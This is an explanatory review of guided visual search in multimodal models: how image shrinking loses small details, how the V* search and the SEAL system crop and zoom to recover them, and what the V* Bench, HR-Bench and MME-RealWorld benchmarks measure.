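# Guided visual search in multimodal models and the high-resolution benchmarks that test it

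## Why multimodal models miss small details in large images

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. A user can show it a photograph and ask what colour the parked van is, or which of two shops stands further left. Models tend to answer correctly when the van fills a quarter of the picture, but they often fail when it occupies a few dozen pixels of a photograph several thousand pixels wide, though a person who zoomed in would find the question easy. Guided visual search methods address this problem by using the question and what the system has seen so far to choose which part of the image to inspect next. Most of them use crop-and-zoom, cutting a region out of the original image, usually enlarging it, and giving it to the model as a further image. Wu and Xie (2023) proposed the idea for multimodal models in *V**, and much of the later work builds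 on theirs.

### From pixels to visual tokens

A typical multimodal model has a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes how these work together in LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model from 2023, and its contemporaries. The encoder divides the image into a grid of non-overlapping patches and produces one vector for each. The connector converts each vector into a visual token, a form the language model accepts. The language model then reads the visual tokens, followed by the question, and generates its answer piece by piece. LLaVA-1.5 takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and uses patches 14 pixels wide, so its language model's only access to the image is a 24 by 24 grid of 576 visual tokens.

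Developers in 2023 mostly reused existing image encoders such as CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. These encoders were trained on square images of a fixed size, typically 224 by 224 or 336 by 336 pixels according to Wu and Xie, so the software around the model resized every image to match.

Later models loosened this constraint in different ways. Google's Gemma 3 still uses a fixed square, but a larger one, 896 pixels wide. Its encoder produces 4,096 patch vectors and averages them down to 256 tokens, so each token covers a block of 56 by 56 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, cuts an image into as many as four tiles and adds a shrunken overview. Each tile and the overview take 576 tokens, according to *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection*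 (2026), so an image takes at most 2,880. InternVL models also divide images into tiles, using up to twelve squares that are each 448 pixels wide.

Alibaba's Qwen models instead resize the whole image and let the number of tokens vary. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model rounds each side of the image to a multiple of 28 pixels, cuts the image into 14-pixel patches, and merges each group of four neighbouring patch vectors into one, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025) reports that Qwen3-VL merges 16-pixel patches, so each of its tokens covers 32 by 32 pixels.

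Models that tile images and models that resize them respond quite differently to larger images. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested both types on the same images at a range of sizes. InternVL, which uses tiling, chooses its grid of tiles mainly by the shape of the image, and raising the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels left the number of tiles unchanged for 70.2% of questions. The Qwen models, which use resizing, increased from about 37 tokens to about 15,000 over the full range of sizes.

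Each of these designs still has a token budget, the largest number of visual tokens allowed for an image, because computation grows quickly with image size. Zhang and colleagues note that multiplying the side of the input by α multiplies the number of patches by α² and the work of comparing all patches with each other by α⁴. Doubling the side therefore produces four times the patches and sixteen times the comparisons. Qwen2.5-VL reduces the number of comparisons in its encoder, where most layers compare patches only within small windows, but its language model must still process every token that the merger passes on. When an image would exceed the budget, the software shrinks it until it fits.

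### What shrinking does to a 40-pixel object

An "8K" frame is usually 7,680 pixels wide and 4,320 high. Shrinking it to a width of 336 pixels, with its proportions kept, divides every length by almost 23. A distant road sign that measured 40 by 40 pixels is then 1.75 pixels wide, and its 1,600 pixels have become about three. Each 14-pixel patch of the small image covers a block of 320 by 320 pixels in the original, so the sign takes up one sixty-fourth of a patch's area. Its lettering is lost, though a strong colour might survive as a faint tint.

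A model that uses one token per 28 by 28 pixels does better, though how much better depends on its token limit. A limit of 1,024 tokens covers about 0.8 megapixels, and a limit of 16,384 covers about 12.8. The average image in V* Bench, Wu and Xie's set of questions about small objects, measures 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, or 3.55 megapixels, and needs roughly 4,500 tokens at full size. The smaller limit therefore shrinks the image by a factor of 2.1 per side, while the larger one keeps it at full size.

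| Input limit | 40-pixel object in the 8K frame | 40-pixel object in an average V* Bench image |
|---|---|---|
| 336 pixels wide | 1.75 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 1,024 tokens (0.8 megapixels) | 6 pixels | 19 pixels |
| 16,384 tokens (12.8 megapixels) | 25 pixels | 40 pixels, no shrinking |

In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen models on V* Bench at four pixel budgets, which reduced the images' pixel counts by median factors of 17, 4, 1.1 and 1.0. Depending on the budget, the same photograph may therefore lose three quarters of its pixels or none before the same model processes it. A score on a high-resolution benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

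Even when the image is not shrunk, a small object takes up little of the input. An object 40 pixels square covers the area of two tokens, out of about 4,500.

### Three ways to fail

The most obvious failure happens before encoding, when the software shrinks the image and loses detail that later reasoning cannot recover. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Divide, Conquer and Combine*, found that accuracy fell as they shrank larger views to one fixed input size. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, count this loss among the main failures even of models built for large images, where it begins once the image exceeds the input budget.

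In other cases the detail reaches the encoder, but the model attends elsewhere. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each token contributes as the model computes its next word. Researchers can overlay these weights on the image. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports that every model tested gave the target region little attention, and that accuracy was higher where that attention was higher. Schild and de Melo propose a mechanism they call attention dilution, in which the model spreads its attention more thinly as an image produces more tokens. They illustrate it with pictures placed on a larger white canvas, where attention shifts to blank areas and a correct answer becomes wrong.

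But Schild and de Melo's own accuracy figures suggest that dilution is the lesser problem. Padding an image in only one direction did more harm than padding it in both (losses of 5 to 18%, against 10% or less), even though it creates fewer tokens. They attribute this to the padded image's unusual shape, which disturbs how the model encodes position.

The remaining possibility is that the model attends to the right place but misreads it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They measured how much more attention the model paid to each part of the image when answering the question than when describing the picture, then compared the box around the correct answer with other boxes of the same size. In most layers of all four models they examined, the answer's box drew more of this extra attention than average, and the effect was about as strong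 when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. One model, for example, answered "ama" where the sign read "moma". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found the same pattern across the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

These findings seem to contradict the reports of low attention, but the measurements differ. *Do MLLMs Really See It* uses attention weights from the final layer only, whereas Liu, Chen and colleagues show that a model's focus on the evidence varies a great deal from layer to layer. A small target can also receive more attention than its neighbours but still only a small share of the total. The TextVQA images are only about one megapixel, so the finding that models attend to the right place may not hold for an 8K frame in which the target has shrunk to under two pixels, leaving very little to attend to.

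A model can misread a detail for two different reasons. The tokens may be too coarse, as when a whole word falls within one or two of them, or the information may be in the tokens but not reach the answer. For *Vision language models are blind* (2024), researchers trained simple classifiers on the encoder's output in two small open models. The classifiers were at least 99.47% accurate on a task about two circles and another about counting line crossings, although multimodal models did badly on such drawings. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) adds that models handle visual detail much better when they have a name for what they see. Neither of the problems in these two papers has much to do with how small the object is.

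### What a crop can repair

If shrinking destroyed the detail, only a crop from the original image can restore it. When the road sign in the 8K frame is cropped with some surroundings as a 336-pixel square, even a 2023 encoder receives the sign at its full 40 pixels. If the model attended elsewhere, a crop helps by removing most of what competed with the target. If the tokens were too coarse, a crop helps because enlarging the region spreads it over more tokens. A crop helps much less when the information was already there and the language model failed to use it.

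Zhang and colleagues cropped TextVQA images around the correct answer, using boxes drawn by human annotators, and gave models the crop alongside the full image. Researchers call this an oracle crop because it shows how well a model would do with perfect localisation (finding the region that holds the evidence). On questions where the answer took up less than 0.5% of the image, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 70.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 65.8% to 75.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The gains on large text were much smaller, which is good evidence that small size was causing the errors. But GPT-4o still missed about a quarter of the small-text questions even with the crop, so those errors need another explanation.

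Enlarging a region of an image gives the model more tokens for that region whether or not it adds information, so a successful crop does not show that the model lacked pixels. Suppose a large image is shrunk to 448 by 448 pixels and encoded as 256 tokens, and the target lies in a block of three by three tokens. Software can crop that block from the shrunken image, enlarge it by interpolation to about 5.3 times its width, and pass it back to the model as another 256 tokens. The model then has about 28 times as many tokens for the target, but no new pixels from the source.

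Ge and colleagues tested questions that a model got wrong at first and right after an oracle crop. In one example, the model could not name a purple object from the shrunken image, although the purple was plainly visible. It answered correctly once those same pixels were enlarged eightfold per side. Overall, enlarging pixels the model had already received fixed 47 to 73% of such failures, even when the first view had 17 times fewer pixels than the source. Enlarging a random region of equal size fixed 1 to 3%. The tests used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and took the target's location as given, so the figures do not measure how well the models can find it.

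Enlarging only the relevant part of an image matters because enlarging the whole image also adds tokens for the irrelevant parts. When Schild and de Melo enlarged whole images by interpolation, several models improved at 1.5 times the original size but declined at larger sizes, and others declined from the start.

### Feature guidance and scene guidance

All of this assumes that the crop lands on the target. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, put the difficulty into a short formula. Let B be the fixed number of tokens and A the area of the view. The density of tokens is then ρ = B/A, and the chance that a view reveals the target is

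P(target visible) = [1 if the target lies inside the view, otherwise 0] × φ(ρ),

where φ is a function that climbs from near 0 to near 1 as density grows. A view of the whole scene makes the first factor 1 and the second almost 0. A close-up in a random spot does the reverse. Either view alone reveals next to nothing, and the benefit appears only when the wide view tells the system where to place the close one.

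A system could avoid the choice by inspecting the whole image, but for the 8K frame that means checking 299 squares of 336 pixels for a single question. Nearly all of them would be irrelevant, and some would contain objects easily mistaken for the target. People search more selectively, using two kinds of guidance identified in vision science research, and Wu and Xie built both into their method.

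Feature guidance comes from what the target looks like. The description of the target, or general knowledge of its category, supplies a colour, shape or orientation to look for, so someone looking for a red kettle is drawn to red things and to rounded things of about the right size. Scene guidance comes from knowing where the target is usually found. Kettles stand on worktops and near sockets, seldom on the floor, so a person who has taken in the layout of a kitchen can ignore most of it.

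The effect of shrinking an image suggests why a model would use both feature guidance and scene guidance. Feature guidance needs some trace of the target in the coarse view, and an object reduced to 1.75 pixels may leave none. A worktop is large enough to stay visible after the same reduction, and it indicates where a kettle is likely to be even when the kettle can't be seen. Scene guidance requires knowledge of which objects go together and where people put them. Language models contain a lot of this knowledge, and Wu and Xie used one to guide their search.

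## V* and SEAL, a search directed by a language model (2023)

Wu and Xie built SEAL ("Show, sEArch, and TelL") out of two multimodal models. One answers the user's question, and the other uses a procedure called V* to search the image for objects the first cannot make out. Both are adapted from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA.

In Wu and Xie's opening example, a user asks about the colour of the liquid in a glass in a picture 1,920 pixels wide. The answering model first responds that the glass needs to be located. The search model identifies the dining table as a likely location, and the system searches there and finds the glass. Given a crop of the glass, the answering model correctly answers that the liquid is green. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, answered pink.

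### Listing the missing objects

The answering model starts with the whole image, which the software pads to a square and shrinks to 224 by 224 pixels. If the model can answer from this smaller image, no search takes place. Otherwise it outputs a message that it cannot answer and a list of the objects it needs.

Models in 2023 often guessed when they could not see what a question asked about, so Wu and Xie had to train their model to say that it could not answer and to name every object it needed. They made 100,000 examples for this from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Some questions asked about objects that were not in the photograph, and others asked for details of objects less than 20 pixels wide and high. Another 287,000 examples taught the model to answer from crops and preserved its general skills.

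The model has therefore learned from examples when to trigger a search, and it has no direct measure of what its encoder lost. Wu and Xie do not report how often it names the right objects, so any mistakes at this stage cannot be separated from other errors in the final accuracy.

### Locating one object

For each object on the list, the software gives the search model an image and asks it to locate the object. Wu and Xie added a special location token to this model's vocabulary. When the model outputs the token, the token's vector holds information about the object and where it might be. Two decoders combine that vector with features of the image. One returns the coordinates of possible matches, each with a confidence score. The other returns a heatmap with higher values where the object is more likely to be.

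If the best match has a confidence above 0.5, the search for that object ends. If not, the software compares the highest value in the heatmap with a threshold,

δ = max(3.0, 6.0 × 0.7^l),

where l is the number of times the software has already split the image. The threshold is 6.0 for the whole image, 4.2 after one split and 3.0 from then on. A peak above the threshold suggests that some trace of the object is visible, and the software uses the heatmap to direct the search. This is feature guidance.

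When the heatmap's peak is too low, the software switches to scene guidance. It prompts the search model for a short phrase describing where the object is most likely to be, then prompts the same model to locate that place. The heatmap for that place replaces the weak one. In one of Wu and Xie's examples, the system is looking for a guard. The search model first gives his likely location as next to the building, then, after a closer look, as the entrance.

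Some of this knowledge about where things belong came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. To make training data, Wu and Xie picked objects missing from a COCO photograph but present in similar ones. They gave GPT-3.5 five captions and a list of the objects in the photograph, but not the photograph itself, and it proposed a likely position for each missing object in fewer than ten words.

### Splitting the image and ranking the parts

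If the search model has not found the object, the software divides the image into four equal parts that do not overlap. The parts usually form a two-by-two grid, but they form a single row or column when one side of the image is more than twice as long as the other. The software gives each part a priority score based on the heatmap and adds it to a priority queue. It then takes the highest-scoring part in the queue, crops it from the original image and repeats the procedure on it.

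Suppose a user asks about the handle of a kettle in a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph of a kitchen. The search might run as follows (the scores are invented).

| Step | Part examined | Best confidence | Heatmap peak (threshold) | Guidance used | Front of the queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole image | 0.12 | 2.1 (6.0) | "On the worktop" | Lower right 0.40, lower left 0.35, upper right 0.15, upper left 0.10 |
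| 2 | Lower right quarter | 0.20 | 2.8 (4.2) | "Next to the sink" | Lower left 0.35, two parts of lower right 0.30 and 0.23, upper right 0.15 |
| 3 | Lower left quarter | 0.34 | 5.1 (4.2) | Trace of the kettle itself | One part of lower left 0.40, two parts of lower right 0.30 and 0.23 |
| 4 | Best part of lower left | 0.83 | Not needed | None, kettle found | Search ends |

The software keeps parts of every size in the same queue, so at step 3 it can return to a larger part. The four smaller parts of the lower right quarter score at most 0.30, so it goes back to the lower left quarter, which scored 0.35 and has not yet been searched. By step 4 the crop is 1,000 pixels wide. In a 224-pixel view of this crop, a kettle 100 pixels across in the original photograph measures 22 pixels, compared with under 6 in a 224-pixel view of the whole photograph.

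Splitting stops when the parts reach a minimum size. If the queue empties without a match above 0.5, the software accepts the best match from the entire search if its confidence is at least 0.3. Otherwise, it records that the object does not exist in the image, so when the search misses an object that is present, the answering model reads a false statement.

For V* Bench, Wu and Xie removed this lower limit and accepted the best match whatever its score. This suits a benchmark whose questions are always about objects in the picture, but it would work poorly for a user who might ask about something that isn't there.

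### How close V* is to A*

The name V* refers to A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. A* keeps a priority queue and next explores the point n with the lowest value of f(n) = g(n) + h(n), as in Oakland University's *A* Search Algorithm*. Here g(n) is the length of the route so far, and h(n), the heuristic, is an estimate of the length that remains.

In V*, the parts of the image take the place of points in the network. Wu and Xie set g to the same positive constant c for every part, and h to minus the part's priority score, so

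f(n) = c − score(n).

The constant does not affect the order, and the part with the highest score always has the lowest f. V* therefore searches by its heuristic alone, which is usually called greedy best-first search.

A* can guarantee the shortest route if its heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance. This guarantee means little for V*, because only one sequence of splits leads to any given part of the image. The efficiency of the search depends instead on how many other parts the system examines first. Wu and Xie acknowledge this difference and say that they want to minimise the number of steps, but nothing in the method prevents a misleading heatmap from sending the search through most of the image before it reaches the right part.

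### The working memory

After the search, the software assembles what Wu and Xie call a visual working memory. It contains the question, the whole image, and a crop of each object found, along with its coordinates. The answering model uses all of this to produce the final answer.

Each image in the memory normally takes 256 visual tokens, but a second connecting network can compress it to 32. When the search has found one or two objects, each object's crop keeps all 256 tokens and the whole image gets 32. With three or more objects, each crop also gets only 32, so the model has much less detail about each object.

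The answering model needs the coordinates for spatial questions, because separate crops of a broom and a chair do not show which is further left. Teaching it to compare the coordinates was surprisingly hard. When Wu and Xie trained the model only on 46,000 spatial examples, its error dropped suddenly to zero after a period of training.

### Results on V* Bench

SEAL answered 75.4% of the 191 multiple-choice questions in V* Bench correctly, and GPT-4V 55.0%.

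| System | Attribute questions | Spatial questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 26.7% | 50.0% | 36.0% |
| SEAL's answering model, without search | 38.3% | 55.3% | 45.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 40.9% | 59.2% | 48.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 43.5% | 56.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4V | 51.3% | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| Answering model with GroundingDINO | 62.6% | 61.8% | 62.3% |
| Answering model with OWL-ViT | 60.9% | 65.8% | 62.8% |
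| SEAL | 74.8% | 76.3% | 75.4% |
| Humans | 98.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% |

The comparison between SEAL and GPT-4V is not quite even. Wu and Xie scored the open models by which answer option each model assigned the highest probability, but scored the commercial chatbots on the choice they stated. SEAL's training also gave it an advantage with the benchmark's wording. It included 51,000 attribute examples, many with answers in the form "The [attribute type] of [object name] is [attribute value]", and the benchmark's options follow the same pattern ("The color of the clock is green").

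But familiarity with the wording cannot explain most of SEAL's lead, because the version without search had the same training data and scored 45.0%, below LLaVA-1.5. The search and the memory that holds its results account for the 30-point difference between the two versions.

SEAL scored higher than the same model without search on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are absent (82.4 against 76.5), but lower on MM-Vet, a small test of mixed skills (27.7 against 30.4). Wu and Xie suggest that noise in the grading may have contributed to the lower MM-Vet score. They also found that some questions led SEAL to search for items in diagrams, which the search model often failed to locate.

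### Separating the search from the extra pixels

The two detector rows in the table come from an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system to measure its contribution. GroundingDINO and OWL-ViT are ready-made detectors that take the name of an object and return boxes around possible matches. Wu and Xie replaced the V* search with each detector in turn and filled the working memory with its results. Accuracy rose from 45.0% to about 62%, so an ordinary detector without guided search achieved more than half of SEAL's gain.

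The remaining 13 points, about 25 questions, may come from the language model's guidance, from V*'s ability to examine progressively smaller crops in which the object appears larger, or from both. Differences in image features are unlikely to explain the gain, since the V* search model takes its features from OWL-ViT's own encoder. The ablation can't separate the effect of guidance from that of looking closely at more of the image. A fairer comparison would run the plain detector on the same crops in a fixed order.

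The answering model's low resolution also makes the total gain hard to interpret. Its encoder shrinks an average V* Bench image by a factor of ten per side, so a 40-pixel object becomes 4 pixels wide. The 30-point gain shows how much crops helped a model that receives images at very low resolution. A model that receives the image at full size has less lost detail to recover. Wu and Xie did not test oracle or random crops, which would have shown whether the crop's location mattered.

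### Fewer steps to the target

Wu and Xie tested the effect of guidance more directly in a separate experiment, where they split each image the same way and changed only the order in which the software examined the parts. For the 245 target objects in V* Bench, they measured search length, the number of steps from the whole image to the part where the system locates the target.

| Order of search | Mean steps |
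|---|---|
| V* | 4.65 |
| V* without feature guidance | 5.22 |
| V* without scene guidance | 5.36 |
| Fixed order, all large parts first | 6.62 |
| Random order, all large parts first | 7.18 |
| Random order, finishing one branch at a time | 8.94 |
| Fixed order, finishing one branch at a time | 11.39 |

Guidance saved about two steps, or 30%, compared with the best unguided order. Removing only one of the two kinds of guidance added less than one step, so the two partly substitute for each other. Finishing one branch at a time was slow because the software explored every small part of a wrong quarter before moving to the next quarter.

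An unguided search that takes the large parts first covers the whole image and all four quarters in five steps. Its average of 6.62 steps suggests that most targets could be found after a single split. V* Bench images are therefore too small to test guidance very hard. Guidance might save more steps in an 8K frame, where an unguided search has many more parts to examine, but Wu and Xie did not test this.

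The averages include only successful searches. A failed search goes through the whole queue, so the average over all questions would be higher. Wu and Xie report an average time of 6.0 seconds per target on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and a spatial question usually has two targets.

### Human gaze as a guide

Wu and Xie also compared their heatmaps with human eye movements. They used COCO-Search18, a dataset that records where people look while searching for a named object in a photograph, and kept the cases where the system could not find the object from the whole image. For each photograph, they turned the sequence of fixations (the points where the eyes came to rest) into a heatmap. Each fixation added a soft spot, and the i-th spot had a weight of γ^i, with γ slightly below 1, so later fixations counted less. The system then ran its usual search with this heatmap in place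 of the model's.

Search with human guidance reached the target in an average of 2.52 steps with γ = 0.9 and 2.70 with γ = 0.8, compared with 2.80 for V* and 4.20 for the best unguided order. The heatmaps showed that people tended to fixate on the centre of the image and on prominent objects, while the model marked a larger area where the target might be.

The experiment tested how well human gaze guides a program that splits images into quarters, not how many looks people needed, so these figures don't show that V* searches as efficiently as a person. People also usually end a successful search by looking at the target, which gave the human heatmap an unfair advantage by marking the answer. Consistent with this, human guidance worked better when later fixations kept more of their weight. V* came close to human guidance without this hint, which is a good result for its heatmaps.

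### Where people and models find search difficult

Psychologists have long studied search with simpler pictures. In feature search, the target, such as a red letter among black ones, differs from everything around it in one feature, and people find it almost immediately however many other items there are. In conjunction search, only a combination of features identifies the target, such as a red T among red Ls and black Ts, and people take longer with every item added.

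Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, gave tasks of this kind to three multimodal models and 90 people. GPT-4o had to say which quarter of a picture contained a digit that differed from the rest. When the digit had a unique colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, and its accuracy did not fall as the number of other digits rose to 99. When the digit differed only in shape, accuracy fell as more digits were added. The pictures were just 400 pixels wide, so shrinking them was probably not the main problem. Further training on 100 examples improved GPT-4o considerably, even on pictures more crowded than any in the training set.

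The largest direct comparison of people and models is *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether 1,250 people and three small Google models could tell if a picture contained a solid yellow square, or a yellow cube in three-dimensional scenes. The pictures held between 4 and 256 items. People and models largely found the same versions of the task hard, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their error rates. The models made errors on fewer than 5% of pictures when the target had a unique colour, but on 40 to 50% in the harder conjunction searches with many items.

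One pair of tasks shows that the models lacked a way to narrow the picture down by colour and then look again. In the first task, the yellow square was hidden among yellow circles and blue squares. In the second, blue circles replaced some of these items. People found the second task easier, most likely because they ignored everything blue and had fewer yellow shapes to check. The models, which each answered in a single pass, did worse on it.

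When the target was absent, people took longer but made fewer mistakes, which suggests that they kept checking before they answered no. The models, by contrast, tended to give the same answer regardless of the picture. In the simplest conjunction search, they reported a target in over half of the most crowded pictures that had none. In the hardest three-dimensional version, they tended to answer no instead, missing up to 79% of the targets.

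Zhang, de Winter and colleagues deliberately left out zooming systems such as V*, so their results describe the kind of model that V* was meant to help. V* gives such models the second look that they lack. Like people, it takes longer to report that an object is absent than to find one that is present, because it stops at the first confident match but must search its whole queue before reporting an absence.

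Newer models can spend longer on a difficult picture by reasoning in text before they answer. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) used the number of reasoning tokens as a rough equivalent of human reaction time. In a conjunction search with 32 items, GPT-4o was right half the time, no better than chance, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both reached 98%. GPT-5.5 used more tokens as items were added, much as people take more time.

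Wick reports that the models reversed the human pattern for absent targets in the coloured-letter task. GPT-5.5 used 5.0 extra tokens per item when the target was present and 2.9 when it was absent, whereas people needed 9.2 and 25.7 extra milliseconds. In Wick's other letter task, which asked for a black T among black Ls, GPT-5.5 followed the human pattern, using 3.8 extra tokens per item when the T was present and 12.5 when it was absent. Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly in that task with only three or four tokens per picture, so its token counts are little evidence of how it searched.

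### Limits of the 2023 system

Wu and Xie trained the search model on photographs of common objects, and they say that documents, diagrams and long videos would need further training and new algorithms. The system is also not suited to counting, because it looks for one instance of each object and stops at the first confident match unless several are visible in the first view of the whole image. *Thinking in 360deg* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which Xie co-wrote, adds that such methods search a static image, whereas people turn their heads to look around them.

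The search may also fail when the border between two parts cuts through the target, as Wu and Xie mention in a footnote. Further splitting cannot fix this, because if the first cut divides a road sign in half, every smaller part contains at most half of it. The complete sign appears only in the view of the whole image, where it may be too small to recognise.

A 40-pixel object placed at random in a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel image has about a 2% chance of lying across a border after the first split and about a 7% chance after the second. Wu and Xie suggest letting the parts overlap, or choosing their size and position from the heatmap.

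## What V* Bench, HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld measure (2023–2024)

Wu and Xie tested their search on V* Bench, a set of questions they wrote because most existing benchmarks asked about large, prominent objects. Two benchmarks with similar aims followed in 2024. Wang and colleagues built HR-Bench from 8K images, and *MME-RealWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a far larger set of questions about street scenes, satellite images, charts and traffic. Researchers were still using all three in 2026 to test new zooming methods.

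| | V* Bench | HR-Bench | MME-RealWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 191 | 200 | 13,366 |
| Average size | 2,246 × 1,582 pixels | About 7,680 pixels on the longer side (8K version) or 4,032 (4K version) | About 2,000 × 1,500 pixels |
| Questions | 115 attribute, 76 spatial | 100 about one object, 100 across objects | 29,429 in 43 tasks |
| Answer options | Four or two | Four, in four rotated orders | Five, including "no right answer" |
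| Score from random guessing | 36.0% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Human score | 99.0% | 86.8% (8K), 82.0% (4K) | None in the main results |

### Images and questions

The V* Bench photographs come from SA-1B, a collection that Meta released with a model for outlining objects. Annotators chose the images and wrote the questions by hand, aiming to make the answers hard for a model to guess without finding the object. One attribute question is "What is the material of the stool?", with plastic, wood, steel and bamboo as the options. Spatial questions have two options, such as whether a broom is to the left or right of a folded chair.

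Wu and Xie also made two small exploratory sets, which do not count towards the usual score. One has 30 questions about text on objects. The other has 17 questions that GPT-4V got wrong and SEAL got right, so it can't be used to compare those two systems fairly.

HR-Bench takes its images from DIV8K, an open collection of 8K images, and from the internet. Wang and colleagues describe its questions as manually annotated, but according to their appendix, GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from crops of objects that annotators had boxed. Human experts then removed the ones that were wrong or ambiguous.

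The single-object half of HR-Bench covers text, attributes such as colour and material, and "visual prompting", in which a mark on the image highlights the area the question is about. The cross-object half covers spatial relations, charts and maps. In one type of map question, the model has to work out whether two points lie in the same country.

For MME-RealWorld, 25 annotators and 7 researchers selected images from more than 300,000 candidates and wrote all the questions. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, which are either other text from the image or close to the correct answer. A fifth option, E, lets the model reject the other four. The English part has 23,599 questions in five domains.

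| Domain | Images | Questions | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in everyday scenes | 3,293 | 6,240 | Phone numbers, prices, licence plates |
| Charts and tables | 2,570 | 5,933 | A single value in a financial report |
| Driving | 2,715 | 4,994 | Traffic lights, or what a pedestrian will do next |
| Satellite and aerial images | 1,298 | 3,738 | The number of aircraft, or the colour of a building |
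| Surveillance cameras | 1,601 | 2,694 | The number of people, or the direction a car is facing |

The Chinese part of MME-RealWorld adds 5,917 questions. Some are translations, and others are new questions about 1,889 additional images with Chinese text. Many developers save time by running MME-RealWorld-Lite, a subset of the benchmark.

### How large the images and targets are

Zhang and colleagues claim that MME-RealWorld has the highest average resolution of any comparable benchmark, but their comparison table leaves out V* Bench and HR-Bench. V* Bench images average 3.55 megapixels, against 3.0 for MME-RealWorld. HR-Bench includes 8K images, and a full 8K frame has about 33 megapixels. MME-RealWorld contains some very large images, up to 5,304 by 7,952 pixels, but most scores on it reflect much smaller ones.

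The targets can also be large. Zhang and colleagues required only that the target fill no more than a tenth of the image. In an image of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels, a square target of that size would be 548 pixels wide, and still 92 pixels wide after the image was shrunk to LLaVA-1.5's input of 336 pixels. Many targets are much smaller, and the driving questions focus on objects that fill less than a hundredth of the image. A square filling a hundredth of the same image would still be 29 pixels wide after shrinking, compared with under two pixels for the distant road sign in an 8K frame.

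The average image in V* Bench or MME-RealWorld also fits within the token budget of many recent models. At one token per 28 by 28 pixels, the average MME-RealWorld image needs about 3,800 tokens, the average V* Bench image somewhat more, and a full 8K frame about 42,000. Of these, only the 8K frame would have to be shrunk to fit a budget of 16,384 tokens. For a model with that budget, V* Bench and MME-RealWorld mostly test how well it uses details it has already received, while HR-Bench 8K also tests whether it can recover details lost when the image was shrunk.

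### Skills other than search

Of the three benchmarks, V* Bench comes closest to testing search alone. Each question names one or two objects in the image, and answering it is easy for a person once those objects are found.

HR-Bench tests more varied skills. A model could locate both points on a map and still not know which countries they are in. Chart questions also require arithmetic. Wang and colleagues asked models for sums and averages from bar charts with 30 to 200 items. The best model, GPT-4o, got half of them right, while the others did little better than chance. In the visual prompting questions, a mark shows the model where to look, so it needs to do little searching.

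SEAL, which led on V* Bench, scored only 35.6% on HR-Bench 8K and 28.8% on its cross-object half, where guessing gives 25%. Maps and charts were unfamiliar to its search model, but the published scores don't separate the effect of this from that of the larger images.

Nearly half of the English questions in MME-RealWorld test something besides finding one small object. Questions about charts and tables make up 25%, counting tasks 16%, and questions about how a driving scene will develop or how a driver should react 6%.

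Crop-and-zoom helps less with some of these questions. In one surveillance image, the model has to count 133 vehicles. A close-up of any one area gives only part of the total, so the model would have to cover the whole image without counting a vehicle twice. Cropping is better suited to reading a number in a table, but a tight crop could cut off the row and column headings needed to interpret it. Zooming in also can't show for certain which way a car will turn.

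The benchmark's perception questions test reading, recognising, locating and counting, and are separate from its reasoning questions. Qwen2-VL had the highest perception score in the original tests, but its results varied by domain: 81.4% on text in everyday scenes, 70.2% on charts and tables, 44.8% on satellite images, 37.3% on surveillance images and 34.6% on driving.

Zhang and colleagues combine such figures in two ways. Qwen2-VL's perception score is 59.0% if every question counts equally and 53.7% if every domain does, so two papers could report scores more than five points apart for the same answers.

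### What changes between HR-Bench 8K and 4K

HR-Bench 4K uses the same questions as HR-Bench 8K. Wang and colleagues cropped its images from the 8K originals, around the objects each question is about. The crop also changes things other than resolution, so the difference between a model's two scores does not measure the effect of higher resolution alone.

If the 4K crop keeps the proportions of the original, it removes nearly three quarters of the picture, including many objects that a model could mistake for the target. The target then fills about 3.6 times as much of the picture, and is 1.9 times as wide when software shrinks both versions to the same size. Because annotators marked the objects before the cropping, HR-Bench 4K is in effect a loose oracle crop, with the first step of the model's search already done.

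The effect on scores differed a great deal between models and types of question.

| Model | One object, 8K | One object, 4K | Across objects, 8K | Across objects, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, 76 billion parameters | 69.0% | 82.0% | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.2% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 70.0% | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| InternVL 1.5, 26 billion parameters | 69.3% | 69.5% | 46.5% | 51.8% |
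| Humans | 94.0% | 90.0% | 79.5% | 74.0% |

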